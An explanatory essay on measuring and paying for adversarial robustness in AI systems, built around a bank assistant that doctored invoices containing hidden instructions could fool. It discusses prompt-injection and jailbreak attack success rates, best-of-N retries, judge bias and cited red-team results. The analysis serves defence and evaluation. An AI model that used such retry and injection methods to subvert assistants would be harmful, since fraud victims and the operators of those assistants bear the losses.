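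The bank's expected loss is roughly the number of doctored documents that customers upload, multiplied by the share that fool the assistant and the average sum lost each time. The published tests give a rough idea of the share that fool the assistant, but not of how many doctored documents customers upload. The bank can estimate that number more easily than any benchmark maker can, for example by checking a sample of uploaded documents for hidden text.

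## Can robustness be scored on the same scale as fairness and accuracy?

Robustness can appear on the same scorecard as fairness and accuracy, but it should not be averaged with them. Although all three can be percentages, a robustness percentage means little without a description of the attack used to measure it.

### Average loss and worst loss

Developers train a model by choosing a loss function, which puts a number on how wrong an output is, and then looking for the settings that make the loss small. In ordinary training they minimise the average loss:

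min over θ of E[ L(f(x; θ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's settings, f(x; θ) is its output for the input x, y is the correct answer and L is the loss. E is the average over a fixed distribution of cases, meaning a fixed pattern of how often each kind of case turns up. In adversarial training, developers minimise the worst loss that an attacker could cause in each case:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

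The attacker picks the change δ that does the most damage, and the developer picks the settings that limit that damage. Qi and colleagues use the contrast between accidents and attacks to explain why safety and security specialists think differently. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so a large enough sample gives a good estimate of how often they happen. Past frequencies are a poor guide to what attackers will do next because attackers change their methods.

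Qi and colleagues add that if a fault happens by accident once in a million times, an attacker may be able to trigger it every time. Suppose an odd string of characters makes the bank's assistant display the wrong account number, and one in a million ordinary documents contains that string. If customers upload two million documents a year, the bank should expect about two such errors, too few to affect the assistant's 95% accuracy score. A fraudster who discovers the fault can change the distribution of cases by putting the string in 10,000 invoices. The same model will then make an error each time a customer uploads one.

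The second formula still contains an average, so robust accuracy is a share of test inputs, just as ordinary accuracy is. If the bank tested its assistant on 4,000 questions, its 95% has a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points, which more questions would shrink. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because the formula also contains a maximum, which testers have to estimate with the attacks they have. This adds a second error that only a better attack can reduce.

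A model's robustness score can vary widely with the attack used to measure it. In September 2026, Anthropic published tests of how often hidden instructions could take over its models during coding jobs. An attacking program built by Gray Swan succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5. Gray Swan then trained a stronger program for longer and on more varied attacks, and it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts on the same 40 scenarios. Both programs had practised on the test scenarios, which real attackers can rarely do, and Anthropic regards the second as a stress test, not a forecast. Still, a scorecard could correctly have given this model about 97% or about 9% for robustness, depending on which program was used.

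### A hundred attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. Suppose each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1% and the attempts are independent. One attempt fails with probability 0.99, and a hundred all fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If each of K independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, that chance passes 50% after 69 attempts. The risk grows with each attempt because the attacker can discard the failures and use a single success. Ordinary accuracy doesn't fall with repeated use, so a customer who asks a 95% accurate assistant a hundred questions can expect about five wrong answers.

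Real attempts are rarely so uniform. Imagine two tests, each with 100 scenarios and a 1% success rate for single attacks. In the first, every scenario has a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt, while in the second, one scenario always breaks and the other 99 never do. Although the single-attempt rate is the same in both tests, after a hundred attempts at each scenario the attacker will have broken about 63 scenarios in the first and only one in the second.

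Published results lie in between. For Claude Opus 4.5, the formula gives a 99% success rate within 100 attempts, based on the single-attempt rate that The Decoder reported, but the measured rate was 63%. Some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others. Anthropic's coding test shows the same pattern. The first attacking program had 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios. If the scenarios had been equally vulnerable to it, it would have broken nearly all of them at its 2.68% success rate, but it failed to break 13. Anthropic published this result both as a 2.68% success rate by attempt and as a 67.5% success rate by scenario.

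Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use a few attempts per request to predict how well a model will withstand many. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. When the number of attempts N is large, the share of requests that the model withstands every time then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small if many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. Suppose a model withstands all 100 attempts on 60% of requests. It will withstand 1,000 attempts on only about 24% of them if α is 0.4, and on about 48% if α is 0.1.

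Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict attack success rates at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth. Anyone who puts a single attack success rate on a scorecard must therefore decide how many attempts to allow. For the bank, a sensible number would be how many doctored invoices a fraudster could send before somebody noticed.

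### When are two attack success rates comparable?

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the tests must measure those quantities accurately. The paper argues that many published comparisons fail one or both conditions.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the first condition with a medical example. No doctor would judge a new drug by comparing its two-year survival rate with the old drug's three-year rate. But researchers made a similar comparison when they reported that their jailbreak succeeded 89% of the time and a rival only 31%, because their method in effect had 392 chances at each request and the rival had one. With a 1% chance of success each time, a method given 392 chances would succeed at least once 98% of the time. Chouldechova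 and colleagues also asked an older model, Llama 2, for harmful material, repeating each request 50 times in the same words at a setting that made its answers highly varied. It complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of 17 purpose-built jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 88%, though that study used a different judge.

Tests can fail the second condition because of the requests they use. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of ten requests about politics in the same set, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if the model complied. A model that sensibly answers such questions looks unsafe on the test.

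The judge, usually another AI model, can also distort the result. If a is the true share of harmful answers, the judge will on average report

a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR

where TPR is the share of harmful answers it catches and FPR is the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. Suppose two systems each give harmful answers half the time. The judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones. For the second system, the figures are 76% and 16%. The judge is right 80% of the time about both, but it reports success rates of 60% and 46%. This is the same arithmetic that gives a lender's selection rate for a group of applicants. In effect, a judge has to satisfy equalized odds across the systems it compares, so people who measure robustness have a fairness problem of their own.

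Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much a jailbreak's measured success can depend on how answers are scored. They ran eight jailbreaks on three small open-weight models and scored the answers in three ways. Jailbreaks that translated a request into a less common language, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a success. When a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing, the rate was 2.7%, and the translation attacks fell from first place to last. On one model, 31 of the 50 final answers the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English.

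Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed a ranking. A rewriting attack beat a fictional-story attack 64% to 32% under the original rules but lost 16% to 66% under the new ones. The models were small and the researchers did not repeat the full experiment, so these numbers don't indicate how current systems would perform, but they show how much a test's rules can affect its result.

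Even a single model can score differently on two versions of the same benchmark. In July 2026, Schneier on Security quoted a 2.0% chance of breaking Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported a 4.8% chance on an updated version of the benchmark, which had nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The September test also passed some requests to an older model, as Anthropic's products do, but Anthropic found no sign that this weakened robustness. A bank that didn't know the benchmark had changed might conclude that the model had become more than twice as vulnerable.

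Comparisons are much more reliable within a single test, where every system faces the same attacks, number of attempts and judge. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting attack success against the number of attempts, and caution against combining everything into one indicator. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) add that testers should report results across variants of an attack. They found that even the most successful variant failed on some requests where other variants worked, so a company that fixes only the weaknesses counted in the headline figure may remain vulnerable to other variants.

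### Similar inputs, similar outputs

People who want a common scale can reply that fairness and robustness have more in common than this suggests. Statistical parity and equalized odds compare groups, but individual fairness demands that similar people receive similar treatment. Adversarial robustness demands that an image or document with a tiny change receive the same answer as the original. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, put both into one definition. For two inputs x and x′ and a classifier D,

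if d(x, x′) ≤ ε, then d′(D(x), D(x′)) ≤ δ

Here d is the distance between inputs, d′ is the distance between outputs, and δ is now the largest distance allowed between outputs. For images, d might compare pixels, and for loan applicants it might compare income and debts while ignoring sex.

Gupta and colleagues built a monitor, Clemont, that checks this condition while a system is in use. It stores every past input with its output. For each new decision, it searches for earlier inputs that were close to the new one but got a clearly different output. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and lists them for a human to examine. The monitor works without access to the model's internals, and it ran on models with more than 350 million parameters, taking between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per decision.

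The monitor was tested on image classifiers, with some of the images altered, and on models that make decisions about people. It found violations in every case except a few that tested fairness. Models trained to be robust or fair had fewer violations, but many still had some.

The bank could use such a monitor on its loan model. Suppose the model rejects one applicant and approves another whose finances are almost identical. The model may have treated the two differently because of their sex, or the second applicant may have found a small change to the form that fools the model. Or the two may fall on opposite sides of a reasonable cut-off. The monitor would raise the same alarm in each case, and the bank's staff would have to find out the cause.

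In its strictest form, individual fairness is a worst-case requirement, as robustness is, because it covers every possible pair of similar people, including pairs who never apply. The shared definition therefore weakens any claim that fairness is always about averages and robustness about worst cases.

But the monitor only measures what happens in practice. As Gupta and colleagues point out, a model with no recorded failures can still fail on inputs it hasn't yet received. If an attacker submits only a doctored image, the monitor may have no original to compare it to. The definition also requires only consistency, so a loan model that rejects everyone satisfies it perfectly.

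A second reply is that fairness doesn't have a universal score either. A lender's fairness score depends on whether the lender measures statistical parity or equalized odds. Nguyen and Do (2025), in *RAISE*, call the choice of fairness metric "highly context-dependent". Dependence on the threat model is therefore not a good reason to exclude robustness from a scorecard.

A robustness score is still less reliable than a fairness score. Once a lender has chosen its fairness metric and data, any two competent analysts will calculate the same number, but competent attackers given the same model and threat model may get very different results, as the two versions of Gray Swan's program did.

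### RAISE's combined score

RAISE, which Nguyen and Do published in October 2025, is an attempt to put robustness and fairness on one scale. It scores models that work with tables of data, such as loan models, on explainability, fairness, robustness and sustainability, and keeps accuracy separate. Nguyen and Do convert 21 metrics to scores between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal, and average them within each dimension. The average of the four dimensions is the "Responsibility Score".

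The robustness score has three parts. The first is the drop in accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, an attack that moves each input slightly in a direction that increases the loss. The second estimates the smallest change to an input that would make the model misclassify it. The third measures how sharply the loss responds to small changes in the input.

Nguyen and Do trained three kinds of neural network to similar predictive performance on each of three public datasets, on credit risk, hospital readmission and income. On the credit data, the scores were as follows.

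| Model | Explainability | Fairness | Sustainability | Robustness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron (a simple network) | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Tabular ResNet | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Transformer | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

The three models predict about equally well but differ widely in other ways, which supports measuring more than accuracy. But the overall score is a poor guide for a bank that worries about attackers. The ResNet is less explainable, less fair and less robust than the transformer, yet it scores 0.11 higher overall because the transformer uses far more computation, which lowers its sustainability score. Without sustainability, the transformer would average 0.77 and the ResNet 0.67.

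The robustness score has a similar problem. The ResNet lost four points of accuracy under attack and the simple network lost five, yet the ResNet's robustness score is much lower, at 0.61, because it got zero for the third part, sensitivity. Someone who read only that score might think the attack had been unusually successful against the ResNet.

On the other two datasets, every model scored at least 0.98 for robustness. The models may all have been robust, or the attack may have been too weak to tell them apart. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, whereas stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the best direction each time. Nguyen and Do recommend looking at the profile of four scores rather than the overall number.

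### Averages and minimums

Suppose the bank scores its assistant 0.95 for accuracy, 0.95 for fairness, 0.90 for privacy and 0.20 for robustness. The average is 0.75, the same as for an assistant that scores 0.75 on all four. But the first assistant might send customers to a fraudster's payment page whenever an invoice contains the right hidden text, while the second is mediocre without any weakness that severe.

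Giving robustness more weight makes a low robustness score harder to offset with gains elsewhere, but does not prevent it. If robustness counted for 40% and the others for 20% each, the first assistant would score 0.64, and the bank could still raise that by improving accuracy. A geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, is more sensitive to low scores and gives 0.63, but it still allows some compensation. With any of these averages, a team can raise the score through whichever improvement is easiest, which may be gaining a few points of accuracy rather than fixing a hard security problem.

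The bank could instead set a minimum score for each dimension. If it required at least 0.70 on all four, the first assistant would fail and the second would pass. This fits the moral argument that equal error rates don't help a customer who has paid a fraudster. It also fits security practice. Qi and colleagues note that evaluation in security is "more binary" and that a single successful attack can largely discredit a defence. The bank could still use an average to choose between systems that meet every minimum.

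A minimum has drawbacks too. Its value is partly arbitrary, and teams may stop work once they reach it. Measurement error also matters more with a minimum than with an average. An error of 0.05 in one of four scores changes their average by little more than 0.01, but it can turn a fail into a pass.

A score of 0.70 alone would therefore be useless for robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues argue that a robustness claim must identify the system, the conditions under which it should hold, the behaviour to measure and the result that counts as acceptable. For example, the bank might require that its assistant never show a customer an unapproved payment link when testers get 200 attempts at each of 40 realistic scenarios. The testers could write any document but couldn't see inside the model. The bank would also have to check the judge's verdicts against human ones, although a program can easily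 recognise an unapproved link.

If an attack worked once in 1,000 attempts, 3,000 independent attempts would produce at least one success 95% of the time. So 3,000 failures in a row are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, but only for attacks like those in the test. A cleverer attack might succeed at once, so the bank should hire testers who adapt their methods to its assistant rather than rely on a fixed list of old attacks.

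The test should cover the whole assistant, including its safeguards, because it may be impossible to ensure that the model itself never follows a hidden instruction. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 in ten of 110 scenarios with Anthropic's extra safeguards off, and in none with its strongest safeguards on. The attacks were a fixed set first developed against an older model, so the second result doesn't prove that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker. It is still the result that matters to a customer, who uses the assistant with its safeguards on. The bank's link filter would also count as part of the assistant.

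A passing robustness result also goes out of date. Owotogbe and colleagues warn that changes to the data, the model or the way a company uses it can make earlier robustness results unrepresentative. Such changes can affect accuracy and fairness results in the same way, but a robustness result can also go out of date when someone publishes a better attack, even if nothing at the bank has changed. The scorecard should therefore show the test date and the attacks used, and the bank should retest when the assistant or the known attacks change significantly.

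## What does robustness cost, and when is the cost justified?

Making a system harder to attack usually makes it worse at something else. Robust image classifiers tend to lose several percentage points of accuracy on ordinary pictures, while a well-defended chatbot refuses a few harmless requests and uses a little more computing power. Whether these losses are justified depends on how often people attack the system, how much damage they do, and whether a defense with fewer drawbacks would stop them.

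### How adversarial training lowers accuracy

Adversarial training minimises the worst loss an attacker could cause, so the model has to stop using any clue that an attacker can easily reverse, even one that is useful when nobody is attacking.

Suppose a classifier can use one strong clue, which is right 90% of the time, and 400 faint ones, each right only 55% of the time. If the faint clues err independently, a majority vote among them is right about 98% of the time, so an ordinary model will rely on them. But a tiny change to the input can reverse a faint clue, and an attacker who can make tiny changes everywhere can reverse them all. An adversarially trained model has to rely on the strong clue instead, which makes it much harder to fool but about eight points less accurate. Raff and colleagues likewise argue that robust models are less accurate because they ignore weak signals that are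 "correlative but useful".

The real loss is often about that large. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models of the same design. The most robust model classified 78.8% of unaltered pictures correctly and 62.1% under attack, while the best ordinary model classified 91% of unaltered pictures correctly. Papers on robustness rarely include a comparison with ordinary models. As Bunzel points out, a company that reads that a robust model is 84% accurate can't tell whether it would give up two points or ten. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2024, and the gap had been narrowing, so today's loss may be smaller.

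Developers can partly choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a training method that controls this tradeoff with an adjustable margin. With a small margin, the models lost almost no ordinary accuracy but were much less robust. Giving up more accuracy can also add little robustness. In one comparison from *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), training a model against a stronger attacker lowered its ordinary accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised its accuracy under the toughest attack only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

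Robust training is also expensive. Raff and colleagues estimate that it takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the computation of ordinary training, and a company that retrains its model every quarter pays for that computation each time.

### Who loses the accuracy

An average loss of eight points can hide much larger losses for some categories. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same network with and without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten equal-sized categories. Adversarial training raised the error rate from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats and from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars, so the gap between the two grew from 9.5 points to 28.7.

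Cats also gained the least protection. Under attack, the ordinary network misclassified every picture, while the adversarially trained network misclassified 82.7% of cats but only 34.3% of cars. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) suggests this happens because cats look like dogs and deer, while cars look like few other things in the set, and because adversarial training minimises the average loss over all pictures, regardless of how the loss is spread among them.

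A simplified example shows how this happens, and also why making a classifier fairer can make it less robust. Suppose a classifier gives each picture a score and calls it a cat if the score is above some threshold, and a car otherwise. Cars score −2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Cats score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so their scores are more spread out and they are harder to recognise. There are as many cats as cars, and an attacker can move any score by 1. The table compares three thresholds, using formulas from Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*.

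| Aim | Threshold | Cars wrong | Cats wrong | Average error | Average error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | −0.67 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 28.6% |
| Fewest ordinary errors | −0.34 | 4.9% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 25.3% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 0.24 | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.1% | 23.0% |

A developer who worries about attacks moves the threshold away from the cars. The cars are so tightly packed that a small move puts many of them out of the attacker's reach, while causing errors on a smaller number of cats. The average error under attack falls, but the model is now much less accurate on cats than on cars, even when nobody attacks.

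A developer who wants equal error rates has to move the threshold towards the cars instead. Fewer cats are then misclassified, but an attacker can cause many more cars to be misclassified. Tran and colleagues prove that, in a setting like this one, the fair threshold minimizes the average distance between examples and the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes.

They found the same pattern in neural networks that guessed age or ethnicity from photographs of faces, a task they call ethically flawed. The more heavily they penalised differences between groups, the closer the examples lay to the boundary. Boundary errors, correct answers that an attacker can overturn, were up to 9% larger in the fairer models. When they trained for robustness and fairness together, the two goals still conflicted.

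The usual loss functions cause part of the problem because they penalise a badly wrong answer without limit, so a few examples the model can't get right can move the decision boundary a long way. Tran and colleagues capped the penalty and got fair models with fewer errors under attack. Xu and colleagues started with adversarial training instead and added a rule that no category's error may exceed the average by more than a set amount.

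Robustness and fairness often conflict, but not inevitably. The proof by Tran and colleagues treats the categories the model predicts as the groups, assumes that the harder category is more spread out, and defines fairness as equal overall error rates. A lender that used statistical parity might get a different result. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the field, describes a study in which robust training with mathematical guarantees made models fairer, and combining it with a method for reducing bias improved both fairness and robustness.

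### Changing one quality and measuring the rest

Kemmerzell and Schreiner (2024) tested such conflicts more broadly in *Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI*. They trained classifiers to guess gender from photographs in four datasets, tried to improve one quality at a time, and measured the effect on the others.

| Change to training | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|
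| Methods for fairness | Fairness, but only in the most biased models | Robustness and explainability, and in the other models fairness itself |
| Differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individuals' data | Privacy | Fairness, explainability and accuracy |
| Local Gradient Alignment | Robustness and explainability | Fairness, privacy and accuracy |
| More varied training images | Robustness, explainability and accuracy | Privacy and fairness, slightly |

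According to Stanford HAI, differential privacy lowered accuracy by up to 33 points in some configurations, but that figure measures the effect of privacy, not robustness. More varied training images made the models both more robust and more accurate. A company that hasn't tried this inexpensive improvement can't yet claim that robustness would lower its models' accuracy.

No method improved all four qualities at once. Based on the fairness results, applying a fairness method to a model with little bias may make the model less fair and easier to attack.

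### Refusals and other costs in language models

A language model can resist manipulation and still be just as good at mathematics. Users are more likely to notice when it wrongly refuses a request. For example, a customer who wants to avoid being cheated might ask a bank's assistant how fraudsters fake invoices and get no answer because the question sounds criminal.

Standard tests can miss a defence's tendency to refuse harmless requests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examined jailbreak defences that refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions on science, mathematics and programming. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, the undefended model refused 12.2%. One defence raised that rate by 8.3 percentage points and another by 16.1. The paper's own defence raised it by 3.3, so the increase depends heavily on the defence's design.

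Anthropic's safeguards show how quickly the cost can fall. In 2025 the company introduced classifiers that screen conversations for jailbreaks. In automated tests reported in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the screen and 4.4% of the time with it. But according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes the next version, the original used 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real traffic, which limited its use.

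The new version refuses 0.05% of requests, or about 500 in a million instead of 3,800. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that it needs only about 1% more computation, because a lightweight probe of the model's internal activity checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. Protection didn't suffer, at least against the testers Anthropic used. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would. These are a developer's results for its own product, and they concern jailbreaks, so they don't establish that a screen against doctored invoices would need as little extra computation or refuse as few requests.

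Developers can also train the model itself, in a rough counterpart of adversarial training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) takes harmful requests that a model refuses when asked plainly and trains it to give the same refusal when they are disguised, for example as a role-play. The paper reports that this makes the model safer with minimal loss of capability.

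Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence. Stanford HAI describes Cecchini and colleagues' 2024 evaluation of 11 language models. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B did well on robustness but scored only 0.39 and 0.42 out of 1 for avoiding toxic output, while Llama 2 7B scored 0.98. But different companies trained these models in different ways, so the scores don't show that making any one of them more robust would make it more toxic.

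### Why both sides cite the trade-offs

People who want to include robustness in responsible AI argue that someone has to weigh it against everything else. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) considers fairness, privacy, robustness, explainability and uncertainty measurement, and for every pair gives examples of how improving either one can harm the other. It concludes that developers must deal with them together. In *Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023) similarly describe how tensions between principles make it harder for developers to follow them. In the example with cats and cars, a fairness team that moved the threshold to −0.67 would see its fairness metrics improve and would have no reason to notice that it had made the classifier easier to attack.

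People who want to keep security separate from responsible AI can cite the same experiments. They might argue that resisting attackers is not just another way of treating people well, because more robustness often means less fairness. On this view, the two goals are different, and each needs specialists who will argue for it.

Conflict with fairness or performance is not enough reason to exclude robustness from responsible AI, because the qualities already included conflict too. Statistical parity and equalized odds, for example, are usually incompatible, yet people count both as fairness. The trade-offs are a reason to let one person or committee choose between a slightly fairer model and a slightly more robust one after seeing both sets of results. Whoever decides need not run both teams. The choice will require judgment because, as Stanford HAI notes, there is no shared framework for measuring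 or comparing these trade-offs.

### A break-even condition

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies have no immediate need for robust models, and support this by comparing the expected cost of errors with and without a robust model.

Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error on an attacked input costs cₐ. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. Assume also that attacks have no effect on the robust model, which simply makes its usual mistakes on attacked inputs. The average cost per input is then

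ordinary model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp

robust model: cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z)

The two are equal when

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z

The left side is what the robust model saves by getting attacked inputs right, and the right side is what it loses through extra mistakes on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to

z = Ap

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, z, the most accuracy a robust model can lose and still break even, is 0.95 points. The robust model must then be at least 94.05% accurate. Most robust image classifiers lose far more than 0.95 points. At the average loss Bunzel found on ImageNet, about one input in ten would have to be an attack for the robust model to break even.

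Errors rarely cost the same, though, as Raff and colleagues acknowledge. A borrower whom a lender approves by mistake may still repay, or a court may make them. A fraudster who tricks the model may have moved the money abroad by the next morning. Solving for z with unequal costs gives

z = cₐpA / (cₙ(1 − p) + cₐp)

If an error on an attacked input does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises from 0.95 points to 8.7, so a robust model that is about 86.3% accurate is good enough. On ImageNet, the share of inputs that must be attacked for robustness to break even falls from one in ten to about one in 90.

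Real robust models don't stop every attack. If they are right only 47% of the time under attack, the ImageNet average, the break-even share with equal costs rises from about 10% to 15%. Many attacks on ordinary models also fail, which makes robustness less valuable still. Raff and colleagues cite a study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of an image model succeeded at most a third of the time.

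Robust training also has to save enough to cover its extra cost. With equal error costs c, a robust model saves c(Ap − z) per input, which must exceed the extra training cost per input. Suppose robust training costs an extra $1 million and the model will process ten million inputs, or 10 cents per input. If A is 95%, p is 1% and z is half a percentage point, an error must cost more than about $22 to justify the expense. If z is greater than Ap, the robust model increases error costs, so robust training isn't justified even if it costs nothing extra.

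The loss permitted under Raff and colleagues' condition, Ap, rises with A, because an accurate robust model gets more of the attacked inputs right. This implies the opposite of their claim that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate, which would make robustness useful mainly for models too poor to use.

### Which attacks are realistic?

Raff and colleagues argue that p is usually close to zero for the average company. They rate white-box attacks as impractical because someone with that much access generally has an easier way to do harm. For instance, an attacker who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can edit the medical record more easily than alter the scan so that a model misreads it.

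The ratings vary when attackers know less. Data poisoning is "unrealistic", because attackers would have to change a lot of data and companies can check where their data came from. Stealing a model or extracting its training data is "solvable", mainly through differential privacy. Kemmerzell and Schreiner's experiments suggest that differential privacy can have serious drawbacks, although Raff and colleagues note that companies can tune how much noise they add. Only evasion, in which someone alters an input to get a wrong answer, is "realistic". The ratings are the judgements of the three researchers, who say the ratings don't apply to every company.

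They then went through eight cases that others had presented as real-world attacks, and found that most did not require a robust model. In the most expensive, criminals took $77 million from a Chinese government tax office that used facial recognition to approve invoices. The criminals used deepfakes to animate stolen photographs of other people. A more robust face recogniser might have helped, but the office could have asked for fingerprints, or made people register in person and given them a digital key.

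Some of the other attacks made little sense for the attacker. Researchers showed that a printed patch on a hat could defeat facial recognition, but the patch would draw attention to the wearer. Other researchers copied a translation service for one pair of languages. The whole service covers more than 100 languages, so an attacker would have to repeat the work over 5,000 times to copy it, and could just as well build a new service.

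The clearest exception was Cylance, an antivirus program that used machine learning to recognise malicious files. Attackers could take the program apart, find text that it associated with harmless files, and paste that text into harmful ones. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the only workable defences in this case, because the company had to give its model to anyone who bought the product and so couldn't hide it behind other protections.

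### Cheaper protections

Much of the case against robust models is that companies have other defenses. A company can digitally sign each training example and its label to detect later tampering, and restore an older copy of the data if it finds any. These measures don't help if the data was bad when the company collected it, but the attacker then has to get false examples past the people who label them.

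A company can defend against evasion by making people identify themselves before they use the model, adding hand-written rules that the model can't override, or retraining often enough that an attack stops working soon after someone develops it. It can also have experts check a random sample of the model's decisions. Raff and colleagues recommend this to everyone, because it limits how large p could be without the company noticing. The bank could have experts check a random sample of uploaded invoices and use the results to estimate p for the formula.

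These measures also have drawbacks. Customers dislike extra identity checks, and somebody has to maintain the rules. But these drawbacks are often easier to predict than those of a robust model, and the measures don't lower the model's accuracy.

Raff and colleagues still recommend robust models as part of the defence for governments, companies that supply models to others, and organisations that offer attackers a high reward, such as banks. They also expect the case for robust models to strengthen as companies fix their ordinary security problems and attacking the model eventually becomes the easiest way in.

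### Chatbots and agents

The argument fits an internal forecasting model better than a public chatbot, partly because of its case studies. Raff and colleagues took most of them from a public list of attacks on AI and left out those that relied only on human effort, such as the manipulation of Tay. But a fraudster can write a hidden instruction in an invoice by hand, in plain English. The bank can't judge how worried to be about such attacks from case studies that exclude them.

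Detailed knowledge of the model isn't always hard to get, either. If the bank builds its assistant on an open-weight model, a fraudster can download the same model and practise on it, much as attackers could with Cylance.

The costs of ordinary mistakes and successful attacks also differ more than in most image classification. Suppose an ordinary mistake by the assistant costs $5, because the customer has to ask again or ring the bank, while a successful invoice attack costs $2,000, or 400 times as much. Even if only one document in 10,000 contains an attack, robustness is then worth a loss of 3.7 points of accuracy under the formula, so a robust assistant that was about 91.3% accurate would be preferable to a vulnerable one at 95%.

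The bank may have to give up far less than that. If a screen wrongly refused 0.05% of requests, as Anthropic's does at most, and stopped every attack, its benefits would make up for its errors once about one document in 760,000 was malicious. If it stopped half the attacks, the threshold would be about one in 380,000. These figures leave out the cost of running the screen, and nobody has shown that a screen for invoices would work as well. Still, much of the case against robustness depends on z being large, and for chatbots it can be very small.

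The formula also treats p as fixed, but it partly depends on the bank's decision. Fraudsters share methods that work. If they learn that one bank's assistant will pass on a false payment address, they will send its customers more invoices. A low p measured before launch may therefore not last. A defence that makes attacks unprofitable may reduce how many are attempted as well as how many succeed.

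### Costs that fall on other people

A company that applies the formula will naturally enter its own costs. Raff and colleagues define an attack as an attempt to subvert a company's interests, and most of their advice is for managers. But in the invoice case the customer loses the money. If the bank doesn't refund it, the attack may cost the bank only $50 in staff time and complaints.

The cost ratio is then ten to one instead of 400 to one. If one document in 10,000 contains an attack, the bank would accept a robust assistant only if it were at least 94.9% accurate. If the bank counted the customer's loss, 91.3% would be enough. When the robust assistant's accuracy is between those two figures, the bank saves money by leaving its customers exposed.

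This is a strong reason to treat robustness as a matter of responsibility as well as business risk. Fairness raises the same problem, since a lender that wrongly rejects a good payer loses some interest, while the applicant may lose a house. Liability or a promise of refunds would make the bank bear some of the customer's loss. Without them, a bank that wants to take reasonable care has to deliberately include that loss in its calculations.

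Robustness can also reduce accuracy unevenly. The formula uses an average z, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment adversarial training raised the error rate by 23.5 points for cats and 2.9 for ships. If a loan model's accuracy losses were as uneven across groups of applicants, a robust version could pass the break-even test and still be unacceptable. The lender should calculate z for each group before deciding whether to use it.

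### A robust model and a secure system

Raff and colleagues use "robustness" only for the model's own resistance to attack, so a company can have a robust model without a secure system, or the reverse. A model that ignores every hidden instruction will not stop a thief who can edit the bank's list of approved payees, while a link filter can make a system fairly safe even if its model often follows such instructions.

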